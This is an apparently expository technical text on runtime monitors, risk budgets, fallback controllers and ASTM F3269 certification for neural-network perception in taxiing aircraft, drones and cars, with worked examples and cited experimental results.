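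## Can the error bound be checked without knowing the true state?

A perception contract lists the estimates that the control loop can tolerate in each true state. A tester who knows the true state can check whether the estimate is listed for that state, but an aircraft on the taxiway has only the estimate. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), a paper on safe control with unfamiliar measurements, describes the same obstacle as an unknown error function that separates the estimate from the true state.

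Researchers have tried three approaches that do not require the true state. An engineer can work backwards from an estimate to the states that could have produced it, track where the vehicle's commands must have taken it, or add a second instrument. Only the second instrument tests the error bound directly. Working backwards assumes the bound holds, while tracking avoids that assumption but needs an accurate model of the vehicle's motion.

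| | Working backwards | Tracking the commands | Second instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the monitor reads | The current estimate | Every estimate since the start | The estimate or command, and another measurement |
| What it presumes | The inferred set contains the true state | A known start, an exact motion model and a safe way to stop | A limit on the instrument's error |
| What it guarantees | Safety while the set contains the true state | Safety whatever the network reports | Safety whatever the network reports |

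### From an estimate back to the possible states

The *preimage* of an estimate z is the set of states for which the contract allows z, M⁻¹(z) = {x : z ∈ M(x)}. For the toy aircraft with the fixed 4 m bound, it is the range from z − 4 to z + 4, which contains the true offset if the network conforms to the contract.

A reading of 1.5 m gives the range [−2.5, 5.5]. The controller corrects by −0.75 m and the disturbance adds at most 2 m, so an aircraft anywhere in the range stays within 6.75 m of the line. In the run that ends off the strip, however, the aircraft is at 7.5 m when the network reports 1.5 m. This 6 m error puts the true offset outside the range, and nothing in the reading indicates this.

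A preimage monitor based on a correct contract would almost never raise an alarm. Such a contract keeps the vehicle in the invariant for every estimate it allows, so no state in the preimage is in danger. The monitor would raise an alarm only for a reading that the contract allows nowhere on the strip, which for the toy aircraft means any reading beyond 12 m. Such a reading would prove that the contract had been violated, but TaxiNet can't produce one because its outputs are normalised.

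Preimages are more useful when the existing controller can't tolerate the network's usual errors. Miao and colleagues trained the second network, which corrects their perception, on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates collected in three hours of simulated driving. It is a Bayesian neural network, so its weights are random and repeated queries return a spread of possible states. The controller uses the riskiest of these.

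Their proof needs a measure of risk under which any command that keeps the riskier of two states safe also keeps the other safe. Distance to the car ahead naturally works this way, since braking that is hard enough at 10 m is hard enough at 20 m. Steering is more difficult, because the 4 m correction that brings the toy aircraft back from 8 m on the right would push it off the strip if it were really 5 m to the left. A set of states that covers both sides of the line may therefore have no riskiest state. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk measure by trial to satisfy the condition.

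All 54 of their cruise-control scenarios were safe with perfect perception, which is also the baseline for the 2.8% increase in driving time. The 33 recoveries among the 45 unsafe scenarios were unevenly spread across the steering methods:

| Steering method | Unsafe without the correction | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The weather, roads and perception software were the same for all three methods, so the steering must have affected how often the true state fell outside the inferred set or how much harm that did. One possible reason is that the training data came from runs with a safe controller, and the other methods may have taken the car into states those runs rarely reached.

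Sun and colleagues call their version an *inverse perception contract* and tested it on a real drone landing on a pad. The perception software finds a printed marker without using a neural network. The contract is a small trained network that takes the drone's own state and the reported position of the pad and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the pad, and also large ones, because an ellipsoid that filled the room would always contain the pad but would be useless.

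The drone lands only if the ellipsoid fits inside a box 10 cm long, 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. Otherwise it flies to the near surface of the ellipsoid and measures again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, but in only one of 10 when the researchers replaced the learned ellipsoid with a tiny one around the reported position.

The ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of test measurements. That figure must come from more than the roughly 300 measurements the paper describes, because one miss in 300 is 0.33%. When the researchers increased the camera's buffer from one image to five, the images lagged further behind and the miss rate rose to 11.05%. The contract doesn't take the lag as an input, so the drone would have received no warning.

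Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the miss rate, but it is probably too loose to help. One term is 12√(p/N) times a factor that depends on the training settings and on how sensitive the network is to its parameters. With more than 8,000 parameters (p) and 5,000 samples (N), the limit exceeds 100% unless that factor is below about 1/15.

The drone also had two advantages over an aircraft that taxis by camera. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the drone's position, so only the pad's position was uncertain. The pad stayed still, which made a second measurement possible.

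### A monitor that reads only the estimates

Păsăreanu and colleagues don't assume any bound on the perception error. They compute the *weakest assumption*, which contains every sequence of estimates that is certain to keep the aircraft safe. Their coarsest model of TaxiNet has three bands, with edges 2.7 m to either side of the line, and three headings, and it counts any breach of Boeing's safety limits as an error. They first confirm that the model never reaches an error with perfect perception, then compute the assumption in five steps:

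1. Combine the model of the controller and the aircraft with the safety property, so that every violation leads to a single error state. Hide everything that the monitor won't receive, which leaves only the estimates.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft's own motion leads from some state to the error and the monitor can't prevent it, that state counts as an error too.
3. Group together the states that the same sequence of estimates could lead to. If one of them is an error, the whole group counts as an error.
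4. Allow every estimate that the model never produces at that point, since it can do no harm there.
5. Delete the error state. What remains is a small state machine. The monitor follows it and stops the aircraft when an estimate arrives for which the machine has no next state.

The third step makes the monitor conservative, because a sequence of estimates passes only if it is safe for every state the aircraft might be in. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that hiding more information can only make the assumption more restrictive. In some systems no sequence is certain to be safe, so the assumption is empty.

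The TaxiNet controller maps the nine possible estimates to three commands, so the monitor only has to follow the commands. This table, worked out from the published model, gives the next state after each command when the aircraft starts in the centre band, pointing straight.

| True state | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | no change | left band, turned left | right band, turned right |
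| Right band, turned right | stop | right band, straight | stop |
| Right band, straight | no change | centre, turned left | stop |
| Centre, turned left | left band, turned left | stop | centre, straight |
| Left band, turned left | stop | stop | left band, straight |
| Left band, straight | no change | stop | centre, turned right |
| Centre, turned right | right band, turned right | centre, straight | stop |

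Some badly wrong sequences of estimates pass the monitor. Suppose the aircraft is on the line and the network reports "left band, turned right", then "right band, turned left", then "centre, straight". The controller responds to all three by going straight, so the aircraft stays on the line. If the network instead reports "left band, straight" and then "centre, straight", the first estimate makes the aircraft turn right into the right-hand band. Going straight from there would take it off the taxiway, so the monitor stops the aircraft at the second estimate.

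The monitor has seven states, one for each row of the table, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 bands, the monitor has 301 states and the model has 92,709. A laptop computed the assumption for that case in 82 seconds. For all seven resolutions that Păsăreanu and colleagues tried, the monitor's size is three times the number of bands, minus two. That is the number of combinations of position and heading the aircraft can reach, because an aircraft that has just turned right can't be in the leftmost band, and one that has just turned left can't be in the rightmost.

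The match explains how a monitor can guarantee safety without knowing the true state. The model has a known start and no disturbance, so the aircraft's position can be calculated from the commands alone, a method called dead reckoning. If the model were exact, the controller could steer by the calculated position and the aircraft wouldn't need a camera.

### What happens when the model is not exact

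The toy aircraft has a disturbance of up to 2 m per step, so the range of possible offsets widens by 4 m at every step. In the failing run, the first command (+3 m) leaves the aircraft somewhere between 1 and 5 m, and the second (+0.5 m) between −0.5 and 7.5 m. The third (−0.75 m) would give a range of −3.25 to 8.75 m, which extends past the edge of the strip, so the monitor stops the aircraft in time. But after five steps the range is 20 m wide and the strip is only 16 m wide, so the monitor has to stop every run by the fifth step, even if the network is perfect.

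*Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes the same effect in more general terms. When a monitor receives data only occasionally, its uncertainty grows quickly and its forecasts become too cautious. The paper proposes choosing the sensor queries that most reduce uncertainty about future safety, which requires a sensor that provides useful information.

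An engineer could use the estimates to narrow the range by combining dead reckoning with the 4 m bound. This catches some violations but misses others. If the aircraft starts on the line and the network outputs −6 m, the preimage is [−10, −2], which doesn't contain the known position, so the bound has failed. Suppose instead that the first reading is −3 m, which is within the bound. The controller corrects by +1.5 m, the disturbance adds 2 m, and the aircraft is at 3.5 m, inside the predicted range of −0.5 to 3.5 m. If the error is then −6 m, the network outputs −2.5 m, and the preimage [−6.5, 1.5] still overlaps the predicted range. The monitor raises no alarm, although the true offset is outside the overlap.

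A probabilistic version would keep a probability for every state and update it with each image. Scarbro and colleagues reject this for taxiing because it requires a model of how each position produces images, which they consider potentially infeasible.

The bands cause a separate problem. "Straight" covers headings up to about 11.7 degrees from the line, and in the model an aircraft that points straight and goes straight never changes band. But a real aircraft that holds a heading of 10 degrees at 5 m/s drifts sideways almost 0.9 m every second and leaves the taxiway after about nine seconds. If the network froze and kept reporting "centre, straight" during this drift, the monitor would accept every estimate.

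### How often the monitor stops the aircraft

Păsăreanu and colleagues added the monitor to a probabilistic model of TaxiNet and confirmed that the modeled aircraft never left the taxiway or turned too far. They then calculated the probability that the network's estimates would violate the assumption during a run. For both versions of the network they tested, this probability approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

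Multiplying the probabilities in the paper's appendix by hand gives a 7.7% chance that the monitor stops the aircraft by the second estimate and a 22% chance by the fourth. The monitor stops the aircraft only when the next command would lead to an error in the model, so 22% is also the chance of an error without the monitor. In the closed-loop study, which used five bands, the combined chance of an error within four steps was about 2.6%. The difference probably comes largely from using only three bands here. With three bands, one wrong turn puts the aircraft in an outer band and a second mistake takes it off the taxiway, while with five bands it usually takes three mistakes. Many of the stops would therefore be unnecessary on a real taxiway.

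The guarantee also depends on how the model treats stopping. A violation ends the run, and a stopped aircraft is safe, but the model does not account for the distance a real aircraft needs to stop.

### Rules for testing the network

If the monitor could read the true state as well as the estimates, the same five steps would give a less restrictive assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues turn this assumption into *local specifications*, rules for testing the network on images whose true state is known. For each true state where some estimates lead to an error, an algorithm permits only the estimates that do not lead to one. The table above contains the same information, since each "stop" rules out the three estimates that produce that command.

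A network that always obeys these rules provably satisfies the full assumption. A tester can apply the rules to single images in any order, whereas testing against the weakest assumption requires whole sequences.

The probabilities in the appendix indicate how much a test against the rules differs from an ordinary accuracy test. The following figures are based on the model's assumption that position and heading errors are independent.

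| True state | Estimate exactly right | Estimate allowed by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | 65% | 100% |
| Right band, turned right | 31% | 74% |
| Right band, straight | 41% | 88% |
| Centre, turned left | 92% | 99.8% |
| Left band, turned left | 31% | 97% |
| Left band, straight | 22% | 99% |
| Centre, turned right | 50% | 90% |

Developers using an ordinary accuracy test would focus on the left band, where the network is right only 22% of the time when the aircraft points straight. The rules direct them to the right band. When the aircraft points outwards, the network is 31% accurate on either side, but its estimates are dangerous 26% of the time on the right and only 3% on the left.

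### What a second instrument leaves for the network to do

If the toy aircraft has an instrument that is never off by more than 3 m, the monitor can guarantee the 4 m bound only by rejecting every estimate more than 1 m from the instrument's reading. Even a perfect network would often fail this test, because the instrument itself can be off by more than 1 m.

Checking the command works better. Let s be the instrument's reading and u the proposed correction. The aircraft ends up within 3 + 2 = 5 m of s + u, so the monitor can accept the command whenever s + u is between −3 and 3 m. If the network is perfect and the controller corrects the whole offset, s + u equals the instrument's error, which is at most 3 m, so the monitor never interferes. When the aircraft is 7.5 m from the line in the failing run, s is at least 4.5 m and s + u at least 3.75 m, so the monitor always rejects the command.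 Steering by the instrument alone would keep the aircraft within 5 m of the line, compared with 2 m for a perfect network.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, divides the work in the same way for a taxiing aircraft and makes the network responsible for performance. The slides describe a system that Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built for the DARPA project that also produced TaxiNet. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centre line without a neural network:

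- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time and is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centre line by conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or less accurate.
- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations and serves as the last resort.

A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and another component commands the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop, depending on its position and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to recover. Collins also included a check on whether the network's input resembles its training data, but used it only to help the system recover after a temporary slowdown or stop.

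Cofer tested the system with networks that were deliberately trained badly, such as one trained only on morning images that had to taxi at 4 pm. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the runs shown, but the slides give no failure rates.

A GPS position calculated by adding up velocities drifts, and a bias of only 0.05 m/s would move it by 3 m in a minute. The Collins system resets the position with the conventional vision monitor. *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway* (2021), a US patent, instead describes correcting it with a neural network's estimate of the distance from the centre line. The corrected position is more useful for navigation, but it is no longer an independent check on the network. If the network estimates an offset of 1.5 m when the true offset is 7.5 m, and the system corrects the GPS position to match, the two will agree despite the 6 m error.

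Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the network. GPS and inertial monitors probably are easier to verify. This is less certain for the vision monitor, because it uses a camera, and glare or a shadow across the markings could mislead both conventional line detection and a network.

When there is no second instrument, redundancy within a single image can partly replace it. Similarly, a GPS receiver with more satellites in view than it needs can test whether their signals agree. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts this test to a landing network. The network also outputs an estimate of its own uncertainty, so the test can separate ordinary deviations from faults.

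For the toy aircraft, the network could report the distances to both edges of the strip, which must add up to 16 m. When the aircraft is 7.5 m to the right of the centre line, the correct distances are 15.5 m and 0.5 m. If glare changes only the first to 9.5 m, the sum is 10 m and the monitor raises an alarm. If the network mistakes another painted line for the centre line and reports 9.5 m and 6.5 m, the sum is 16 m, so the monitor accepts the estimate of 1.5 m.

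## What is left of the guarantee when the monitor is wrong or late?

If a monitor accepts an estimate that an aircraft is 1.5 m off the line when it is actually 7.5 m off, the safety proof no longer applies to that aircraft, although an accident need not follow. The remaining guarantee is probabilistic, and an engineer can bound the risk by sorting everything that can happen into three cases.

### A budget for the remaining risk

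- The assumption holds and the monitor stays quiet. The proof applies, so the vehicle cannot reach an unsafe state.
- The assumption fails and the monitor raises no alarm in time.
- The monitor raises an alarm, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback takes over.

The risk is therefore at most the sum of two terms:

P(unsafe) ≤ P(violation with no timely alarm) + P(alarm, and the fallback fails).

The proof removes the risk only while the assumption holds and the monitor raises no alarm. It does not reduce either term. The sum of the two terms is an upper bound on the risk rather than an estimate, because a missed violation often does no harm, as in the simulated landings of Li and colleagues.

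Suppose the assumption fails once in 1,000 hours of operation and the monitor misses 10% of the failures. Even with a perfect fallback, the vehicle is then unprotected once in 10,000 hours. The usual aviation target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours, which is 100,000 times rarer. To meet it with the same network, the monitor could miss only one failure in a million. The target might be looser for leaving a taxiway at 5 m/s, which might not count as catastrophic, but it would hardly be looser for a camera that guides a landing.

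The learned monitors described so far, such as *TRIM*, miss far more than that.

### How many violations a test needs

If a monitor misses a share m of violations, it catches n independent violations in a row with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, a tester needs this probability to be 5% or less, which requires n ≈ 3/m. The table assumes one violation per 1,000 hours and no misses during the test.

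| Miss rate to demonstrate | Violations the monitor must catch | Hours of operation that contain them | Unprotected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 million | 1 in a million hours |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 3 billion | 1 in a billion hours |

A thousand aircraft taxiing continuously would need about 340 years to collect the violations in the last row. If the monitor missed one violation during the test, the number of violations required would rise from 3 million to about 4.7 million.

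Testers have to stage violations, and a staged violation may be easier to catch than a natural one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* treated the network's predictions on its validation images as if the points that mark the runway lay 184 m in front of their true locations. The monitor's consistency test separated these cases from the ordinary ones, which is good evidence about one large, regular kind of error. Smaller errors, or errors that shift only some of the points, could be much harder to separate. The experiment also did not include an aircraft reacting to the alarm.

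An engineer can also argue that most missed violations are harmless. If only one in 100 leads to an accident, a miss rate of one in 10,000 is enough, and 30,000 staged violations would demonstrate that rate. But the engineer would also need evidence for the one-in-100 figure, which varies a great deal between systems. Violations usually ended badly in the tests of Ruchkin and colleagues, but not in the simulated landings.

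### Misses and violations share their causes

The arithmetic above assumes that violations occur independently of one another and that the monitor's chance of missing one does not depend on what caused it. Neither assumption is realistic for a monitor that reads the same camera as the network. Glare that hides the centre line from the network also reaches the monitor, so the monitor may be weakest on the images most likely to cause a violation.

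*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined simple networks that process the same sensor's data and found it hard to get the correlation between their errors below 0.5, even with separate training data and different architectures. The effect on a risk budget is large. Let p be the probability that the network fails on an image, q the probability that the monitor fails, and ρ the correlation between the two events. Then

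P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)).

If the network and the monitor each fail on one image in 100 and the correlation between their failures is 0.5, both fail on about one image in 200. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one in 10,000. With the correlation, the monitor misses about half of the network's failures, although it is right on 99% of all images. The correlation may be lower for a monitor that works quite differently from the network, and it probably is for one that reads GPS, because glare does not affect a satellite signal.

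Shared causes also distort test results. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of violations in clear weather and 50% in fog. If 90% of the staged violations use clear images and the rest use foggy ones, the measured miss rate is 6.8%, but the real rate is 45.2% if 90% of the violations in service happen in fog.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can undermine both the check on a command and the assumptions behind the fallback. Such a failure would then raise both terms of the budget.

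Perception errors also tend to persist from one estimate to the next. If the toy aircraft starts on the line, it takes three bad estimates in a row to drive it off the strip. When 1% of estimates are bad and errors are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. If the error rate is still 1% but a bad estimate is followed by another 90% of the time, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about one in 120.

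Simulated driving shows the same sensitivity. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) varied how often a car detected the vehicle it was following and how long the gaps between detections lasted. More frequent detection reduced collisions up to a detection rate of about 75% and made no difference beyond that. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect.

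*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, defines the hazard as a sequence of errors. A single wrong position for an oncoming car may not matter, but repeated errors can produce a wrong estimate of its speed and lead the automated car into a dangerous left turn. The argument needs a formula that links the error rate per image to the probability of the sequence. The formula has to change with the conditions, because one cause, such as rain, can produce every error in the sequence.

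### The alarm has a deadline

Suppose the response to an alarm is to stop, and the aircraft can drift another 2 m sideways before it comes to rest. To stay on the strip, it then has to be within 6 m of the line when the alarm sounds. In the run with an error of −6 m, the aircraft is 0, 5 and 7.5 m from the line when the first three bad estimates arrive. If the alarm sounds at 5 m, the aircraft stops within 7 m of the line. If it sounds at 7.5 m, the aircraft may come to rest at 9.5 m, off the strip.

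A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several suspicious images in a row. In this run, the monitor has time to wait for two, but not three.

The aircraft has that spare step only because it started on the line. If it starts 4 m from the line, the same error and disturbance take it to 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 m in one step, so the alarm has to sound at the first bad estimate. A guarantee has to cover every position the aircraft may be in when perception fails, which makes it more demanding in two ways.

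To allow for drift during a stop, the aircraft has to stay within 6 m during normal operation. From 6 m, an error of at most E leads to an offset of at most 3 + E/2 + 2 m, which is within 6 m only if E is at most 2 m. That is half the error that the loop could tolerate without the allowance for drift.

Second, the guarantee does not allow for an alarm that comes one step late if the error in that step can reach 6 m. Even with perfect estimates up to that point, the disturbance can push the aircraft 3.5 m from the line. The late step can then take it to 1.75 + 3 + 2 = 6.75 m, and stopping can take it to 8.75 m. A tighter error bound would not help, because this case already assumes perfect estimates before the failure.

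*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other embodied systems, recommends that designers state a required response and a deadline for every condition they monitor, because detecting a problem doesn't help if it is too late to respond safely. Most of the monitors in the earlier sections have a stated miss rate and false-alarm rate but no stated deadline.

### A controller that keeps its fallback within reach

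*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) builds the deadline into the controller. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step, this controller makes one plan that pursues the task using the network's estimates, and a fallback plan that uses only measurements the network can't corrupt, such as an aircraft's speed. The fallback plan ends in a *recovery set*, where the controller can keep the vehicle safe without full information about its state. For example, a stopped aircraft is in such a set.

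Both plans must begin with the same command, so that the rest of the fallback plan is still available one step later. If an alarm sounds, the controller discards the current estimate and follows the fallback plan it made one step earlier, when the error was still within the bound. Mehmood and colleagues store a plan for a similar reason, but their check assumes that the state is trustworthy or has known uncertainty, while this design is meant to handle estimates that become arbitrarily wrong.

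The theorem requires the error to stay within its bound at every step before the alarm. The alarm can therefore come as late as the step in which the error first exceeds the bound, but no later.

The monitor's alarm signal comes from an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the monitor uses the rebuilding error as its score. To set the threshold, Sinha and colleagues run the vehicle with a supervisor that knows the true state and record the score when the perception error first exceeds its bound. With a tolerated miss rate of 10% and 100 recorded violations, the threshold is roughly the tenth-lowest score.

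This takes care of part of the persistence problem. Images within a run resemble each other, so they cannot serve as independent evidence. But the alarm must come by the first violation, which means that only one image per run matters, and the runs themselves are independent. Sinha and colleagues prove that the probability of missing the first violation is at most

δ + 1/(n + 1) + D,

where δ is the tolerated miss rate, n is the number of recorded violations, and D measures how much the violations in service differ from the recorded ones. D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. In the invented fog example, D is 0.8, because fog accounts for 10% of the violations in the test and 90% of those in service, so the bound promises almost nothing.

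The bound also requires more data when misses must be rarer. Unless the number of recorded violations n is larger than 1/δ − 1, where δ is the target miss rate, the method can only produce a monitor that always raises an alarm. Ten recorded violations are enough for a miss rate of 10%, but a miss rate of one in a million requires a million.

Sinha and colleagues tested the design on an aircraft taxiing in the X-Plane simulator. The network had trained on 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings. In an earlier demonstration without the monitor, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates degraded at once, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway. For the main test, they set the bound at 1.3 m for distance from the centre line and 7 degrees for heading. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the line, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. They used 100 runs in varied weather and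 light to set the threshold and 900 more to test it.

The miss rate stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting. With a tolerated risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would have failed if they had continued. At tolerated risks down to 5%, the monitor almost never stopped an aircraft whose perception error had stayed within its bound.

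This is the most complete test discussed here, because it includes the network, the monitor, the alarm's timing and the fallback in one loop. It still falls far short of the aviation target, since even 900 runs without an accident would show only that the accident rate is below about one run in 300. The test weather also came from the same source as the calibration weather, which makes D zero by design. Finally, the method does not yet allow an aircraft to return to normal operation after it stops.

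### How late measured alarms are

Robot-arm researchers have begun to measure monitor timing directly. Their robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Failures are usually unfinished tasks rather than accidents, but the monitors resemble those for vehicles because both check a large network for signs of trouble.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) measures the time from the start of a failure to the alarm as a share of the run's length. In three of four settings, a learned monitor called SAFE raised its alarms after the failure had begun, and in one of those settings the average delay was 27% of the run. The figures cover only failures that the monitor caught, and they are approximate because a language model marked when each failure began.

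*RESCUE* (2026) tests whether monitors raise the alarm while the run can still be saved. In more than half of the episodes where this could be checked, every monitor in the test raised its alarm too late. The monitors are only partly responsible, because the chance to recover often disappears early in the run. An alarm at a random moment would also have been too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures of one robot policy. On one set of tasks, SAFE-style monitors timed their alarms no better than chance, even though such monitors ranked failures well.

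Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, compare a monitor that checks current conditions with one that looks ahead. They used a highway simulator and planted faults in the planner's commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint. They tested each method in 108 runs.

| Monitor | Share of faults detected | Fallback activations per run | Missions completed |
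|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 44% |
| Checks the current state | 41% | 30.3 | 44% |
| Predicts the effect of the command | 59% | 5.4 | 73% |

The monitor that checked the current state detected two in five faults and did not improve the result. Tsai and Hariri explain that it often intervened when the mission was already in serious trouble. The monitor that predicted the outcome needed far fewer interventions. The faults were in the commands, so the experiment shows the effect of a late alarm but does not test perception. Predicting the outcome would be harder for a camera-guided vehicle, because the prediction starts from a state estimate that may be wrong.

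### When the fallback fails

A fallback can already be unsafe when it is triggered. In one drone simulation by Sinha and colleagues, a quadrotor flies towards a goal on the other side of a busy road and must land if its vision fails. A version that starts planning the landing only after the failure comes down on the road. A version with a prepared fallback slows down before the road and crosses only when it has a plan for landing on the far side. Both versions had a perfect monitor, so the outcomes differed only because of whether a safe landing was still possible.

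Some fallbacks need perception themselves. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city and needs a neural network to detect people on the ground. The fallback for one network then depends on another. They describe a similar difficulty with emergency braking. A laser can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so a car that relies on it must brake fully for both, which is too cautious. A camera can distinguish them, but it can't guarantee that the car will avoid a collision.

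The last resort may also have weaker assurance than the rest of the system. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes driving software that checks each recovery manoeuvre before committing to it. If no manoeuvre passes, the software brakes cautiously, but this braking lacks the assurance of a checked manoeuvre. Such cases belong to the fallback term of the risk budget.

In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) show how much an unverified fallback can matter. They raced one-tenth-scale cars in simulation and on hardware. Twenty times a second, a program computes every position the car could reach in the next second if it keeps its current command. If any of these positions overlaps a wall, an obstacle or the expected path of another car, a slow obstacle-avoiding controller takes over. The main controller regains control after it has proposed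 safe commands for 1.5 seconds.

The three main controllers were one that follows a fixed path, a network that steers from camera images, and a gap follower that heads for the widest open space. The table averages their simulated collision frequencies over 12 combinations of speed, traffic and obstacles, with five one-minute runs of each combination.

| Main controller | Collisions without the fallback | Collisions with the fallback |
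|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 57% | 0% |
| Camera network | 68% | 20% |
| Gap follower | 10% | 17% |

The fallback helped the camera network a great deal but did not make it safe. In two-car races at 1.5 m/s with obstacles on the track, the collision frequency fell only from 100% to 80%. For the gap follower, the average got worse because of the two-car races at 0.5 m/s, where it had no collisions without the fallback and collided in every run with it. A possible reason is that the fallback drives at no more than 0.3 m/s, so the other car may have run into it. The safety check kept handing over control as intended, but as Musau and colleagues point out, nobody had proved that the fallback controller was safe.

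In later experiments, looking further ahead removed all the remaining collisions but made the system use the fallback much more. The check also sometimes ran late. With a time limit of 25 milliseconds, it missed up to 2.8% of its deadlines on a laptop, though almost none on the car's own computer. Musau and colleagues saw no significant effect on performance, which is plausible at these speeds. In a risk budget, however, every missed deadline is a possible late alarm, and 2.8% is far larger than one in a million.

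Uncertainty also reduced how much of the time the camera network drove. With an exact model of the car and its true position, the network drove about 80% of the time. This fell to 38% when the program had to allow for a 45% uncertainty in the model's parameters, and to 1.6% when it also had to estimate the car's position from sensors. A monitor that allows for everything that might be wrong can leave the fallback in control for nearly the whole journey.

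### False alarms also use up the budget

If the fallback is always safe, a false alarm only delays the vehicle. Otherwise, each false alarm is another chance for the fallback to fail. Suppose half of the one-in-a-billion target is set aside for fallback failures. Cheng's robust activation monitor averaged one false alarm every 80 seconds, or 45 an hour. To stay within that half at this rate, the fallback could fail at most about once in 90 billion activations. With one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the limit would be about one failure in 2 million activations.

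A threshold that gives few false alarms in validation may give many in use. *RESCUE* set the threshold of a SAFE-style monitor so that it raised false alarms in 5% of the validation runs, but the rate on the test runs was 26.5%, averaged over three training runs. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also delay or suppress true ones.

The Collins Aerospace system for taxiing aircraft deals with this problem by slowing the aircraft before resorting to a stop. Its stated requirements are to keep the aircraft on the runway or taxiway and to minimise unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft can be a hazard. According to Cofer, the company's engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and issues commands, with a proof that the software is correct. The proof covers the decision logic but not the accuracy of the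 GPS, vision and inertial monitors.

Cofer's tests use badly trained networks, which is a sensible way to provoke violations because such networks make many errors in a short time. But the slides show only individual runs, so an engineer could not use them to estimate either term of the risk budget.

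## What can an aviation authority credit under ASTM F3269?

An aviation authority gives *certification credit* when it accepts a piece of evidence as meeting part of a safety requirement. Normally the evidence is about the component itself. Engineers assess how severe a failure would be, and the severity determines the component's *development assurance level*, as *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more the applicant has to document about how engineers specified, built and tested the component.

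Neural networks fit this system badly. In *ARP6983 / ED-324*, slides on a draft standard for aircraft systems with machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) point out that an auditor can trace conventional source code to its requirements. A design produced by training has no such direct link, so nobody can say which requirement a given weight in TaxiNet serves.

Under run-time assurance, the applicant leaves the network without design assurance and surrounds it with a monitor, a switch and a fallback controller that do have design assurance. The authority then credits the claim that a wrong output can't take the aircraft out of a safe state, but not the claim that the network's outputs are correct.

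### The practice and its two editions

ASTM International, a standards organisation, first published F3269 in 2017. According to ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), drone makers would use it for functions that would take an impracticable amount of effort to certify in the conventional way. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has five parts:

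- The *complex function* is the part without assurance. It can be a neural network, a bought-in component whose source code is unavailable, or a person.
- The *input manager* checks incoming data and passes on only what the other parts may trust.
- The *safety monitor* watches the aircraft, the complex function's output, or both.
- The *switch* connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft at any time.
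- The *recovery function* is the fallback controller.

Every part except the complex function must be *assured*, meaning there is enough evidence that engineers developed it with acceptable rigour. ASTM also distinguishes assured from unassured data, and the assured parts may not use unassured data directly. The input manager has to process that data first, discarding impossible values, such as a compass reading of 400 degrees, and checking whether independently measured quantities agree with a known model of how the aircraft behaves.

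The 2017 edition called assured parts "pedigreed," and its monitor only compared the aircraft's state with its limits. The redline version of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) shows that the monitor may now also read the complex function's output, once that output has passed through the input manager. This could allow monitors on perception networks, provided that they meet the other requirements.

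The monitor uses two limits. The *predefined bounds* mark the edge of the safe region, and crossing them counts as a failure of the whole run-time assurance system. The *trigger threshold* lies inside the bounds and is the point at which the monitor switches. For the toy aircraft, the bounds are 8 m to either side of the line, and the threshold must be far enough inside them to leave room for a late alarm and for drift while the aircraft stops. ASTM therefore requires designers to count every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

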